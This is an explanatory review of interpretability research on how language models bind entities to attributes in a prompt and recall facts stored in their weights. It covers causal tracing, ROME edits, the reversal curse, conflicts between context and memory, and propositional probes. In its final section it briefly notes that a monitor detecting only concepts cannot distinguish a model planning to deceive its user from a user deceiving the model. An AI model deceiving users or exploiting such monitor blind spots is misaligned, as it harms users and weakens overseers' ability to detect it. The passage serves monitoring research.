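Most of the evidence suggests that left-to-right models work out the answer when they reach the question, rather than updating the binding when the facts change. This evidence covers different operations, several model families and more than one method. But the models were small or mid-sized, most of the texts were short and artificial, and two of the main negative results depend on linear probes, which can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form.

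Blocking attention would be a more direct test, because it doesn't depend on guessing the form in which a model stores the state. Take the text "The peach is in Box 1. Put the watch into Box 1. Remove the peach from Box 1. Box 1 contains the". The right answer, "watch", does not appear in the removal sentence. An experimenter could let the model read the first three sentences normally, but allow the tokens of the last sentence to attend only to one another and to the removal sentence. If the model still answered "watch", it must have carried the box's updated contents forward as it read. If it could answer only when the last sentence could also attend to the second, it was still relying on the original statement. The test would be most informative on a model that solves the boxes task reliably, run both before and after training the model to list the contents of every box after each operation,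 because that kind of training produced up-to-date states in the small models.

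## How do bindings in the context differ from relations stored in the weights?

In the earlier example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The text binds Alice to France but does not contain the word "Paris". To output the name of her city, a model also needs a *stored relation* between France and Paris, which it learned in training.

A wrong answer can show whether a model failed to bind an entity in the context or to recall a fact from its weights. Suppose the context says that Carol lives in the capital of Australia and David lives in the capital of Japan. If the model answers that Carol lives in Sydney, it has bound her to the right country but recalled the wrong capital. If it answers Tokyo, it has recalled a capital correctly but bound her to the wrong country.

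In Feng and Steinhardt's patching test, the model answered "Tokyo" for Alice after "Japan" replaced "France", but this doesn't show when it recalled the capital. The model could have recalled the city at the country's token, before reading the question, and later copied the city to the last token. It could also have copied the country to the last token and recalled the city there. Both routes would lead to "Tokyo" because Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations in every layer. The first route is plausible because research on stored facts suggests that much of the recall happens at the entity's own token.

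### How a model recalls a stored fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how a model completes a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by". They studied GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), using about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly. They describe three steps.

1. In the early layers, the MLPs add many attributes of Beats Music to the last token of its name.
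2. The last token of the prompt picks up the relation, "is owned by".
3. In the upper layers, attention heads at the last token use the relation to extract "Apple" from the token that holds the attributes.

To test the first step, they decoded the activation at the last token of each name into its 50 highest-scoring words and measured what share of these appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity. For "Iron Man", the words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The share rose through the layers to nearly half. Switching off the early MLPs at that token reduced it by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for switching off attention there.

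They then blocked the last token's attention to other words, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the entity's name reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, and blocking attention to the remaining words reduced it by 35% to 45%. The remaining words mattered in earlier layers than the name did, so the last token seems to receive the relation before it retrieves the attribute.

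For 68% of the prompts in GPT-2, the output of at least one attention layer at the last token ranked the right answer above every other word. The MLPs did this for only 31%. At the entity's token, the right answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so the attention heads don't simply copy the most prominent attribute. When an attention layer ranked the right answer first, the weights of some head also linked the entity's name to the attribute in 30% of cases in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J. Some of the knowledge therefore seems to be in the attention heads as well as the MLPs.

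How much of a model's factual knowledge is stored in its MLPs may depend on the model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs are important in GPT-type models, but finds that Qwen-based models store facts more in attention than in the MLPs. The first step that Geva and colleagues describe may therefore not apply to every transformer.

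### Finding a fact and overwriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) had already pointed to the MLPs in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which introduced a form of activation patching called *causal tracing*. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made the model less likely to answer "Seattle". They then restored one original activation at a time to see which ones brought the answer back.

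Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at the last token of the entity's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the MLPs' contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Meng and colleagues then tried to overwrite facts there. Their method, ROME, treats one weight matrix W in a middle MLP as a memory that returns a value when multiplied by a key. The key k\* represents the entity, and the value v\* is a vector that makes the model produce the new attribute. The edited matrix is

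Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

where C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For another entity with key k, the output changes by Λ times (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. If we ignore C and give all keys length 1, an entity whose key has a dot product of 0.1 with k\* receives a tenth of the change.

The edit adds the product of two vectors to the matrix, which is how Smolensky binds a filler to a role. The leak to other entities corresponds to what he calls intrusions. Binding can therefore use the same arithmetic in weights as in activations, but the edited matrix applies to every later prompt.

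After ROME edited a false fact into GPT-2 XL, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model gave the new attribute a higher probability than the old one in 100% of 7,500 cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. For similar entities that the edit should not have affected, the model gave the correct attribute the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Fine-tuning on the new fact also succeeded in 100% of cases, but reduced the figure for similar entities to 40.4%.

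These successful edits are weaker evidence of where a fact is stored than they seem. Geva and colleagues cite later work that changed facts by editing weights outside the layers identified by tracing. An edit shows where new information can override a fact, which may not be where the model stored it during training. Researchers still use tracing, however. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats it on Gemma-2-2B and edits layers 3 to 10 based on the results.

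In the example about Alice, editing the model's weights to make Rome the capital of France should lead the model to answer "Rome" for her and for anyone else who lives in the French capital. Swapping the binding labels of France and Thailand would instead lead it to answer "Bangkok" for Alice in this one text, without changing the stored relation between France and Paris.

### Relations that a single matrix can approximate

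The steps between the entity's token and the answer involve many layers, but for some relations a much simpler calculation gives nearly the same result. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximate them with

F(s) ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the activation at the entity's last token in some middle layer, and F(s) is the final vector from which the model predicts the attribute. W is a matrix of how much each number in F(s) changes when each number in s changes a little, which the researchers averaged over eight entities. The vector b is the average of F(s) − Ws over the same entities, and β corrects for W's tendency to underestimate the changes.

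This approximation extends the tangent line to many dimensions. If s and F(s) were single numbers, with F(2) = 7 and a slope of 3 at s = 2, then W would be 3 and b would be 7 − 3 · 2 = 1. With β = 1, the approximation would predict F(3) = 3 · 3 + 1 = 10.

They tested 47 relations, mostly on GPT-J. In 48% of them, the map gave the same answer as the full model for most entities. They also ran the map backwards to find edits that would change the model's answer. For "Miles Davis plays the", this gives a change to the activation at "Davis" that should turn the answer from "trumpet" into "guitar", and such edits often worked. But for the relation between a company and its chief executive, no linear method matched the model more than 6% of the time, even though GPT-J named 69 chief executives correctly. Linear maps therefore describe only some stored relations well.

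Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same spread in the newer OLMo-3-7B. The map matched the model 87.5% of the time for capitals of countries and 7.5% of the time for people's fathers. To predict this spread, they read the activation at the entity's token in a neutral prompt, such as "France is known for", which doesn't mention capitals. They then measured how highly this activation ranked the answer the model gives when asked for the capital. Across 28 relations, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the linear map's success.

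This supports the enrichment step that Geva and colleagues described, since a relation is easier to approximate when its attribute is already prominent at the entity's token. However, the measure is flawed because it checks only the first token of the answer. When the relation was which university a person attended, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map can match it without identifying the right institution.

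No fixed matrix could take the model from Alice to France in the same way, since that link changes from prompt to prompt.

### The two kinds of link side by side

| | In-context binding | Stored relation |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the link | Activations at the tokens of the prompt | Weights of MLPs and attention heads |
| Formation | While the model reads, often from one mention | During training |
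| Duration | As long as the model can attend to the text | Until further training or an edit |
| Ways to change it | New text, or an edit to the activations | Further training, or an edit to the weights |
| Use in both directions | Usually possible | Often only in the direction of the training text |
| Typical failures | Another entity's attribute, or an outdated one | A missing fact, or a plausible guess |

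The last two rows describe tendencies rather than fixed rules. Small models can lose bindings in either direction when a list is long, and a model can recall a stored relation in either direction if the training text states it both ways.

### Facts learned in only one direction

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported the *reversal curse*. They *fine-tuned* models (trained them further on a small set of texts) with statements of the form "B's mother is A", and the models then failed to answer who A's son was. Meng and colleagues had already found the same asymmetry with ROME. Linking the Space Needle to its city didn't link the city to the Space Needle, so changing both directions took two edits.

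Geva and colleagues' account suggests a reason. Training on "B's mother is A" makes the early layers add A to the activation at B's name, but not B to the activation at A's name, where the model would need it to answer a question about A's son. If the sentence is in the prompt, the model can attend to it directly, so it doesn't need the early layers to add B at A's name. It may still need a pointer or an order index to get back to an earlier name, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues found.

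*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares the two cases directly by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. One dataset, from Berglund and colleagues, describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For one group, the name always comes before the description. In the test, the model sees the description and has to choose among four names.

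With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model chose the right name almost every time. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero. Random guessing would score 25%, so a missing reverse link can't fully explain the fine-tuned model's result. Lampinen and colleagues explain that it always preferred names that had come after a description in training, whichever description the question gave. The near-zero score partly reflects this habit, and the gap might have been smaller in a test without such names among the options.

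Two other datasets showed smaller gaps. One used statements about invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and putting them in the prompt had less of an advantage over fine-tuning. The other described a hierarchy of 110 categories with invented names, in which several facts could support the same conclusion. This may be why fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals there.

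As a remedy, they had a model read the training texts in its prompt and write down what follows from them, including reversals, then added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. On the celebrities, this brought accuracy close to the level the model reached with the facts in its prompt. The weights can therefore hold a relation in both directions, but ordinary training on one direction doesn't store the reverse. All these experiments used one model, which is now several generations old.

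### Is the reversal curse a binding failure?

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that it is. They trained small transformers on pairs of opposite relations, such as "wife of" and "husband of". For one set of entities, the training data contained both directions of every fact, so that the models could learn the rule. For a second set, it contained only one direction, and they tested the models on the other.

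When every entity had its own vector, the transformers learned to reverse the facts. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.98. When every entity instead had a two-token name whose tokens also occurred in other entities' names, standard transformers scored 0.0%. A lack of examples can't explain this result, because the training data contained tens of thousands of entities with facts in both directions.

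Wang and Sun propose two causes. The first, *inconsistency*, is that a model represents an entity differently when it reads the name than when it predicts it. In effect, the model has two Mary Stones, one for when the text is about her and one for when she is the answer, and what it learns about one doesn't carry over to the other.

The second cause, *entanglement*, is that training on one entity also changes others with similar names. Suppose an MLP produces the vectors a and b for two entities from hidden activations α and β. If both entities are in the same training step, the change to a is

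Δa = −η‖α‖² gₐ − η(α · β) g_b

where η is the step size, and gₐ and g_b are the gradients for the two vectors, which training tries to move against. If α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), then ‖α‖² is 2 and α · β is 1. The vector a moves in its own intended direction with weight 2, but also in b's direction with weight 1. The second term disappears only if α and β are at right angles.

To test the first cause, they trained a model to predict the next entity's vector instead of its name, which forces the two roles to share a representation. This model learned to reverse facts, though less well as it became deeper or as more entities shared parts of their names. Replacing the layer that recognizes names with one that keeps entities separate improved reversal further. Both changes helped as the explanation predicts, but the researchers had to give the model the location of each entity's representation,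 and they acknowledge that the fix is tailored to this task.

They also use "binding" more broadly than research on prompts does, to mean the link between two representations of the same entity rather than the link between an entity and its attribute. They count Feng and Steinhardt's work as evidence that transformers are good at combining information within a text. If they are right, the reversal curse is a failure to unite what a model knows about one entity, and we can infer little from it about whether the model can match Ann with the pie and Pete with the jam in a prompt.

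Their last experiment suggests that facts in a prompt are not always easier to use than facts in the weights. They generated arithmetic problems that required a model to combine values from 400 to 6,500 facts. Their modified transformer, which had learned the facts in its weights, did better than o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had them in the prompt, and it lost less accuracy as the number of facts grew. The comparison favours the modified transformer, since the other two are general models that had no training on these problems and are now old.

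### When the text contradicts the weights

A binding in the context and a relation stored in the weights can give different answers to the same question. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested this on 31 models from four families, with up to 32 billion parameters. A typical prompt contains the statement that Poland's capital is London, followed by the question of what Poland's capital is. The table shows how often the models answered from memory, averaged over all 31.

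| Relation | Answers from memory |
|---|---|
| Official language of a country | 58% |
| Capital of a country | 30% |
| Sport of an athlete | 22% |
| Author of a book | 18% |
| Headquarters of a company | 7% |
| Founder of a company | 7% |

Some of the low figures occur because the model had no stored answer for the text to override. Without a false statement in the prompt, GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the authors correctly. The figures for capitals and languages are more informative, because all but the smallest models answered at least 85% of those correctly without the false statement.

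Larger models relied more on memory, partly because they know more. Post-training raised the share of answers from memory by 21 percentage points in the instruction-following versions of Ministral-3 but lowered it by 13 points in Qwen3.

The wording of the question could matter more than either. In the paper's results, changes such as replacing the question with the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is" shifted the share of answers from memory by up to 95 percentage points, although the abstract gives the maximum as 80. A model therefore has no single rate of answering from the context.

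How often a model follows a false statement in the context also depends on the surrounding text. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the one-sentence claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that supported it, all 31 models followed the claim more often, with a median increase of 19 points. Placing unrelated prose about plant cells between the claim and the question had no consistent effect. It raised the share of answers that followed the claim from 29% to 93% in one Pythia model, but lowered it by up to 39 points in Ministral-3.

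These differences may explain why other studies report much higher rates. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed the text in 94% to 100% of cases when the prompt gave one source and did nothing to call up the model's own knowledge. The rate hardly depended on how certain the model was of the fact.

### What decides between text and memory

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites earlier work that traces failures to follow the text to attention heads that copy information from the text but fail to keep it, and to MLPs that overwrite it with stored knowledge. Fouilhé and colleagues, who used the ParaConflict dataset, report its creators' finding that heads favouring the text ("context heads") and heads favouring stored knowledge ("memory heads") can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly. Suppressing one head is therefore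 not a reliable way to make a model follow the text.

Fouilhé and colleagues converted the last token's activation at every layer into word probabilities. In every model family they tested, a clear preference for one of the two answers appeared only in the second half of the network.

A false statement in the context can change a model's output without removing the stored attribute from the entity's token. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as that the capital city of England is Oslo, and then begin the sentence a third time. The true answer was the model's first choice in only 2% of cases. But when they applied the linear map for the relation to the activation at the last mention of the entity, the true answer came first in 54% of cases and among the top three in 71%.

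Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, looked for a signal that affects whether a model follows the context or its memory. They varied only the apparent authority of a false claim, from "The grass is definitely purple" to "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple". Qwen2.5-7B followed the first kind of claim in 90% of cases and the second in 14%. They calculated the average difference between activations for high and low authority, using prompts in which the claim was true. Then, in eight layers, they swapped the part of the activation that lies along the direction of this difference between matching prompts with false claims.

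They report that this closed 68% of the gap in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, while random directions did almost nothing. The percentages are less impressive than they sound, because the formula adds the effects of two exchanges:

gap closure = [(p_L←H − p_L) + (p_H − p_H←L)] / (p_H − p_L)

Here p_H and p_L are the rates at which the model follows high- and low-authority claims, and the arrows mark the rates after each exchange. Two perfect exchanges would give 200%, so a value of 68% means that each exchange moved the model about a third of the way on average. The signal has an effect, but most of the difference in authority must reach the answer in some other way.

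The direction was also specific to the kind of question. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from colours closed 9% of the gap, while one learned from materials closed 57%. Shih and colleagues mention earlier work that found a single direction that controls sensitivity to context, but their own results suggest that such a direction may not work equally well for every subject.

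### Two systems, or one process with two sources?

One view is that models use separate systems for relations given in the context and relations stored in the weights. An in-context binding relies on a label or index that the model assigns as it processes the text, which already contains the value. A stored relation relies on weights that map an entity to its attributes. The attention heads also differ, at least partly. The value fetchers that Prakash and colleagues found copy a word from a list in the context, whereas some of the heads that Geva and colleagues found store the link between entity and attribute in their own weights.

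The other view is that bindings and stored relations differ only in how the attribute gets into the activations. In both cases, an earlier token carries the attribute, the last token carries a description of what to look for, and attention heads in the upper layers use the description to retrieve the attribute. In the text about Alice, the token "France" could even carry information from both sources: the label that ties it to Alice, which comes from the context, and "Paris", which the early layers have added from the weights. A head could then find the token by its label and take the city from it in a single step.

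The reversal curse is weak evidence for two systems, because it concerns what training writes into the weights, not how the model retrieves it. Competition between text and memory in the late layers is equally weak evidence for a single process, because two separate systems would also have to add their results to the same last token and would compete there. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) finds that conflicts between two stored facts also appear in the last few layers, in a small set of attention heads, and suggests that the answer comes from whichever circuit the prompt activates most strongly.

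There is strong evidence that models store bindings and learned relations separately, but not that they retrieve them separately. A more direct test would remove the heads that fetch "pie" when a text says that Ann loves pie, then check whether the same model can still name the capital of France. A second test would remove the heads that extract "Paris" and check whether the model can still say what Ann loves. If each removal damaged only its own kind of recall, the model would have two retrieval systems. The result could differ between model families, since Qwen-based models seem to keep more of their facts in attention than GPT-type models do.

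## Does binding come from the architecture or from the training data?

Language models learn to bind attributes to entities during training, and there are two main explanations for why. The first is the architecture. Attention lets a model search earlier tokens and copy information from the one that matches, which is much of what binding requires. The second is the training data. If Ann loves pie in one text and hates it in the next, a network can't memorize the answer, so training favours a method that works for any name and any food. On this view, any network with enough capacity would learn such a method.

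If the architecture matters most, networks without attention should fail at binding even when trained on varied data. If the data matter most, those networks should succeed, and transformers trained on data with little variety should fail to learn a general binding method.

### The case for attention

Two features of attention seem useful for binding. First, the dot product of a query and a key can register a match whatever the two tokens are. Second, because keys are separate from values, a model can find a token by one property and copy a different property from it. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) suggests that both features may help transformers develop symbol-like mechanisms, but does not test this.

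Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, prove that the architecture makes a difference in one family of tasks. In the simplest, a network must output 1 if two symbols are the same and −1 if they differ, and the test uses symbols that never appeared in training. They prove that a network consisting only of an MLP, with no attention, fails this test however much data it gets. A wide enough transformer passes it. With high probability, its error is at most

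C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

where *n* is the number of training examples, C is a constant, δ sets how certain the bound is, and ρ measures the diversity of the data. If the most common symbol appears in one example in 100, ρ is 100 and √(1/ρ) is 0.1. If it appears in one example in 10,000, √(1/ρ) is 0.01. More examples don't reduce this term unless their symbols are also more varied, so even this argument for the architecture depends on diverse data.

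The positive result covers only one-layer transformers whose answers are numbers. The same paper proves that when the answer is a symbol, as in binding, very wide transformers can't even copy a symbol they never saw in training. Language models rarely face this problem because they split an unfamiliar name into familiar tokens.

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) compares architectures on a task closer to binding. Each sequence lists 16 pairs of a cue and a target, and the model must give the targets for three cues. A small transformer reached 100% accuracy within 12 passes through the training data. Mamba, which keeps a fixed-size memory instead of attending to every earlier token, reached 97.8% after 30 passes. An LSTM, an older design that also has a fixed-size memory, scored 0.5%, about chance for 256 possible targets. All three trained on the same varied data, so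 that variety was not enough for the LSTM, at least at this size and with this much training.

### Binding in a network without attention

Li and Webb reach the opposite conclusion in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* They trained networks from scratch on sequences of two entity-attribute pairs and a query, such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". The real sequences used arbitrary tokens in new pairings, so no token predicted the answer by itself.

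To look for a general method, they used a mean intervention to turn queries about the first entity into queries about the second, and vice versa. The *flip rate* is the share of prompts on which the network then gives the other entity's attribute. The averages used in the intervention come from entities outside the test, so a high flip rate means that the same edit works for any entity.

| Network and training data | Flip rate |
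|---|---|
| Transformer, any token can be an entity or an attribute | 100% |
| Transformer, every token has a fixed role in training | 44% |
| Transformer, vocabulary of five tokens | 23% |
| MLP without attention, varied data | 100% |

Li and Webb studied another task in more detail and found a similar pattern. The network is given three tokens that follow the rule ABA or ABB and must complete a new example by the same rule. The flip rate was near 0% with 200 training examples and 100% with 100,000 or more. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, raising the number of rules from two to ten increased the flip rate from 5% to 95%. They also removed features of the transformer one at a time. Giving queries, keys and values the same weights left the flip rate at 100%, and replacing the dot product with a small learned network left it at about 90%. An MLP also reached 100%, but took about 40,000 training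 steps to solve the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

Li and Webb's result is consistent with the proof that MLPs fail, because Boix-Adserà and colleagues test networks on symbols absent from the training data, while Li and Webb's test prompts are new combinations of tokens from the training vocabulary. The MLP also has a separate set of weights for each position in the input. With five tokens, it can learn to compare the fifth with the first and the third. A text with twenty pairs would require many more comparisons, and attention makes all of them with the same weights.

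### What the flip rate leaves open

A task with two pairs, like the lookback experiments with two characters, can't distinguish an arbitrary label from an order index. The first entity in these sequences is also always the first token, so the network might have learned token position instead.

The edit also changes only the query. Any network that solves this task must represent whether the query matches the first or the second entity, and the edit may simply reverse that signal. Without a test like Feng and Steinhardt's, in which exchanging the labels on both sides restored the original answers, a flip rate of 100% is weak evidence that an entity and its attribute share a label.

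The effect of fixed roles is also hard to interpret. Fixed roles give the network a shortcut on the ABA and ABB task, because a token's identity reveals its role, but not on the binding task, where knowing that Alice is an entity and "tall" is an attribute doesn't show whether Alice is tall. If Li and Webb measured flips on prompts with the roles reversed, as they did for fixed roles on the other task, the 44% may partly reflect trouble with tokens in unfamiliar places. Ordinary language is closer to the fixed-role condition, because names are usually entities and foods usually attributes, yet swapping labels in LLaMA-30b changed nearly every answer.

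The result for five tokens is easier to explain, because a vocabulary that small allows at most 800 different prompts and a network could memorize them all. But the averages could include at most three entities, so some of the failures may come from a noisy edit.

### How a small transformer learns to follow variables

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) follows one transformer through its training to examine how it arrives at its solution, which final flip rates don't show. The model had 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters, and learned from 450,000 short programs. Each program has 16 lines that assign a digit or another variable to a variable, and a last line naming the variable whose value the model must give. If the program contains "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", the value of z is 8, and finding it takes three steps. The programs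 require between one and four steps and include other assignments as distractors.

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | About 12% | Answers with some digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Mostly answers with the digit on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | 99%, then over 99.9% | Follows the chain of assignments |

The shortcut in the middle phase came from the data. Wu and colleagues favoured long chains when they generated the programs, and long chains tend to start near the top of the program, so the digit on the first line was often the correct answer.

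To find the final mechanism, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of a chain and patched the resulting activations into the original run. In the example, attention heads in the middle layers copy the 8 to the "b" in "q = b", and then to the "q" in "z = q". Heads in the last layer move it to the end of the program. At the token after each equals sign, the network stores the digit in one set of directions and the name of the variable on the left in another. Swapping activations between programs along only the digit's directions had the predicted effect in 92% of cases, and along only the name's directions in 87%. Each of these tokens therefore works like a memory cell with a name and a value. Because the cell contains the variable's name, this mechanism is closer to the lexical mechanism of Gur-Arieh and colleagues than to an abstract label.

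The network also kept its shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, it still copied the digit straight to the end in an early layer, and it used the longer route mainly when the shortcut would fail. For chains of four steps, patching could trace the digit only through the second step, so the account of the general mechanism is incomplete for the hardest programs.

This experiment used one architecture and one way of generating programs, so it can't show whether the architecture or the training data mattered more. It does show that a transformer can learn to bind variables without a component designed for it, and that the data can determine which shortcut the model learns first.

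### Changing the data but not the architecture

A better test of the data's role is to train the same network on different material. Buzeta and colleagues did this with the small transformer that relied on order at first and on content after training on pictures. On lists longer than any in its training, training on pictures raised its average accuracy from 37.2% to 69.5%, adding filler tokens to the text instead raised it to 57.5%, and doing both raised it to 83.6%. Since the architecture stayed the same, the training data must have changed the method. But Enouen and Galhotra changed the mixture of signals by varying only the attention and position embeddings, so the architecture can also affect which method a model relies on.

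For larger models, the best evidence about the role of training data concerns computer code. Kim and Schuster had suggested that models learn to track entities from code because programmers must keep track of the values of variables. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* tests this on the boxes task by comparing models with versions trained further on code. The code versions of Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek 7B did consistently better on boxes whose contents had changed. The gains were small for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 8B. The two models in each pair share an architecture, so the additional training must explain the difference. However, no third version was trained on the same amount of extra ordinary text, so some of the gain could come from more training of any kind.

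Training on mathematics did not consistently help. Prakash and colleagues had found that arithmetic training improved Llama-7B on lists of boxes whose contents never change. In the boxes task, the same arithmetic-trained model, FLoat-7B, scored 89% on boxes whose contents had not changed, compared with 98% for Llama-7B. On boxes whose contents had changed, FLoat-7B scored 5.9% and Llama-7B scored 4.3%, and neither beat a random baseline. The prompts differed between the studies, so the benefit of arithmetic training seems to depend on how the task is posed. The mathematics datasets were also much smaller than the code datasets in several comparisons.

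Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, argue that models learn to bind late because common symbols such as "=" dominate the early training updates, leaving little signal for learning what each variable refers to. When they blocked the updates from such symbols in a small transformer, it learned variable assignments sooner, though they report only one random seed. They also fine-tuned two larger models to fill in missing variable names. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy on Python from 33.5% to 34.3%, and to 36.2% when training also rewarded certain heads for attending to where the variable was defined. These small gains suggest that fine-tuning mostly adjusts an ability the model already has, as Prakash and colleagues also concluded.

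### Do small networks show how large ones learn?

Large models also contain symbol-like mechanisms. Yang and colleagues studied Llama3-70B on a version of the ABA and ABB task with two complete examples, which the model solved 95% of the time. For the prompt "cat pen cat, sun map sun, hat cup", the answer is "hat". Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads. Heads in early layers compare the words in each complete example and record which role its last word plays. Heads in middle layers use these roles to predict the role of the missing word, and heads in late layers find the word with that role, "hat". Removing the most important heads in any group quickly brought the probability of the right answer to zero, while removing the least important heads in the same layers did so only when almost all were gone.

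Li and Webb's small transformers developed only the early heads. They solved the task by gradually rotating the representation of the two query words, so that the correct one lay in the directions the output uses. A small network can therefore solve nearly the same task as a large one with a partly different mechanism, so it is risky to assume that they bind in the same way.

Model size also matters, which neither explanation predicts. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, trained probes on saved checkpoints of the Pythia models, using prompts with six bindings. In the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, the probes became more accurate during training, reaching 65% to 71% by the end. In the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, they stayed near or below the 17% expected from guessing among the six attributes. All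 five models share the same training text and basic design, so neither diverse data nor attention was enough for the two smallest. However, the probes read only one middle layer and could have missed information elsewhere.

Li and Webb's transformer was smaller still, with roughly 100 million parameters, and it learned its task, which had only two pairs. But it also had nothing else to learn. A language model of similar size must learn grammar, facts and much else from the same text, so it may learn binding less well. This would also help explain why Feng and Steinhardt's label swaps worked better in larger models.

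The order in which models learn may differ too. In early checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, Zhou found that the model's state after a question depended on the person named in the question. By 42 billion tokens of training, it depended instead on the order of mention, a change that came before the model could answer reliably. The network that Wu and colleagues trained went roughly the other way, from a shortcut based on position to a method based on names.

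Following a large model's checkpoints shows when binding appears but not why, because the model sees more data, and more varied data, as training continues. To separate the causes, researchers could take a checkpoint from before binding appears and continue training several copies on equal amounts of text. In one copy's text, each name would nearly always have the same attributes. In another's, the names would have new attributes in every passage, and a third copy would get more code. At each later checkpoint, the researchers would exchange the labels of the entities, of the attributes, and of both, using lists of at least three pairs where the attributes appear in a different order from the entities. If varied pairings cause binding, these exchanges should start to have the expected effects much later, or never, in the copy with fixed attributes. To test the role of attention, researchers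 could train a Mamba model of the same size from scratch on the original text and check whether it recalls as many bindings as the original model after the same amount of training.

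## Can bindings be read out of a model, and does the model use what is read?

If the concepts "nurse", "chef", "Peru" and "Singapore" are all active in a model, we can't tell from that alone who lives where. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this matters for safety. A model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model, so a monitor that detects only concepts would respond to both the same way.

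A method for reading bindings has to compare tokens rather than look for a "binding feature" at a single token. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that binding labels may encode information by reference, so a label may have no meaning in terms of the model's input or output. For example, we learn nothing from label 0 at "Ann" until we compare it with the label at "nurse".

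### From activations to a list of facts

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt introduced *propositional probes* in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024), presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. These probes turn a model's activations into a list of statements, such as that Ann works as a nurse. The main experiments use Tulu-2-13B, a Llama 2 model further trained to follow instructions. Each text gives a country, an occupation and a favourite food for each of two people, so a complete list has six statements.

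The first component is a set of four *domain probes*, which recognize 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations. The direction for "nurse" is the average layer-20 activation for that word minus the average over all occupations. At each token, the probe picks the occupation whose direction has the highest dot product with the activation, or none if every product is below a threshold. These 131 directions can express 4,260 different statements about a person.

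The second component has to pair names with attributes. Feng and Steinhardt's mean interventions could swap labels, but they didn't show how a name's label relates to the matching label on a country. The new method searches for this relationship in four steps.

1. Take a text that binds two names to two countries, and move the labels of each pair of items to their midpoint. The model can no longer tell who lives where, so it gives the right answer a probability of about 0.5.
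2. Add a small vector x to the first name and subtract it from the second. Do the same to the countries with another vector, y.
3. Measure F(x, y), the average probability of the right answer. It should rise above 0.5 only if x and y restore matching labels.
4. Compute H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF(x, y), the matrix of second derivatives. Each entry shows how strongly one direction in the names and one direction in the countries work together to restore the binding.

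In the earlier toy model, where the third of three numbers held the label, F would be roughly 0.5 + c·x₃y₃ for small changes, so H would have a single nonzero entry, c, in the third row and third column. In Tulu-2-13B, H has 5,120 rows and columns. Feng and colleagues use a singular value decomposition, H = USVᵀ, to find the directions that affect F most. They keep the top 50, which span what they call the *binding subspace*. They call the search Hessian-based because H is part of a matrix of second derivatives known as the Hessian.

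The binding score for two tokens s and t is

d(s, t) = ZₛᵀUS²UᵀZₜ

where Zₛ and Zₜ are their activations in layer 15, and U and S now contain only the top 50 directions and their strengths. In words, we take the tokens' coordinates in the subspace, multiply the matching coordinates, weight each product by the squared strength of its direction, and add up the results. Each attribute then goes to the name with the highest score.

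### One text worked through

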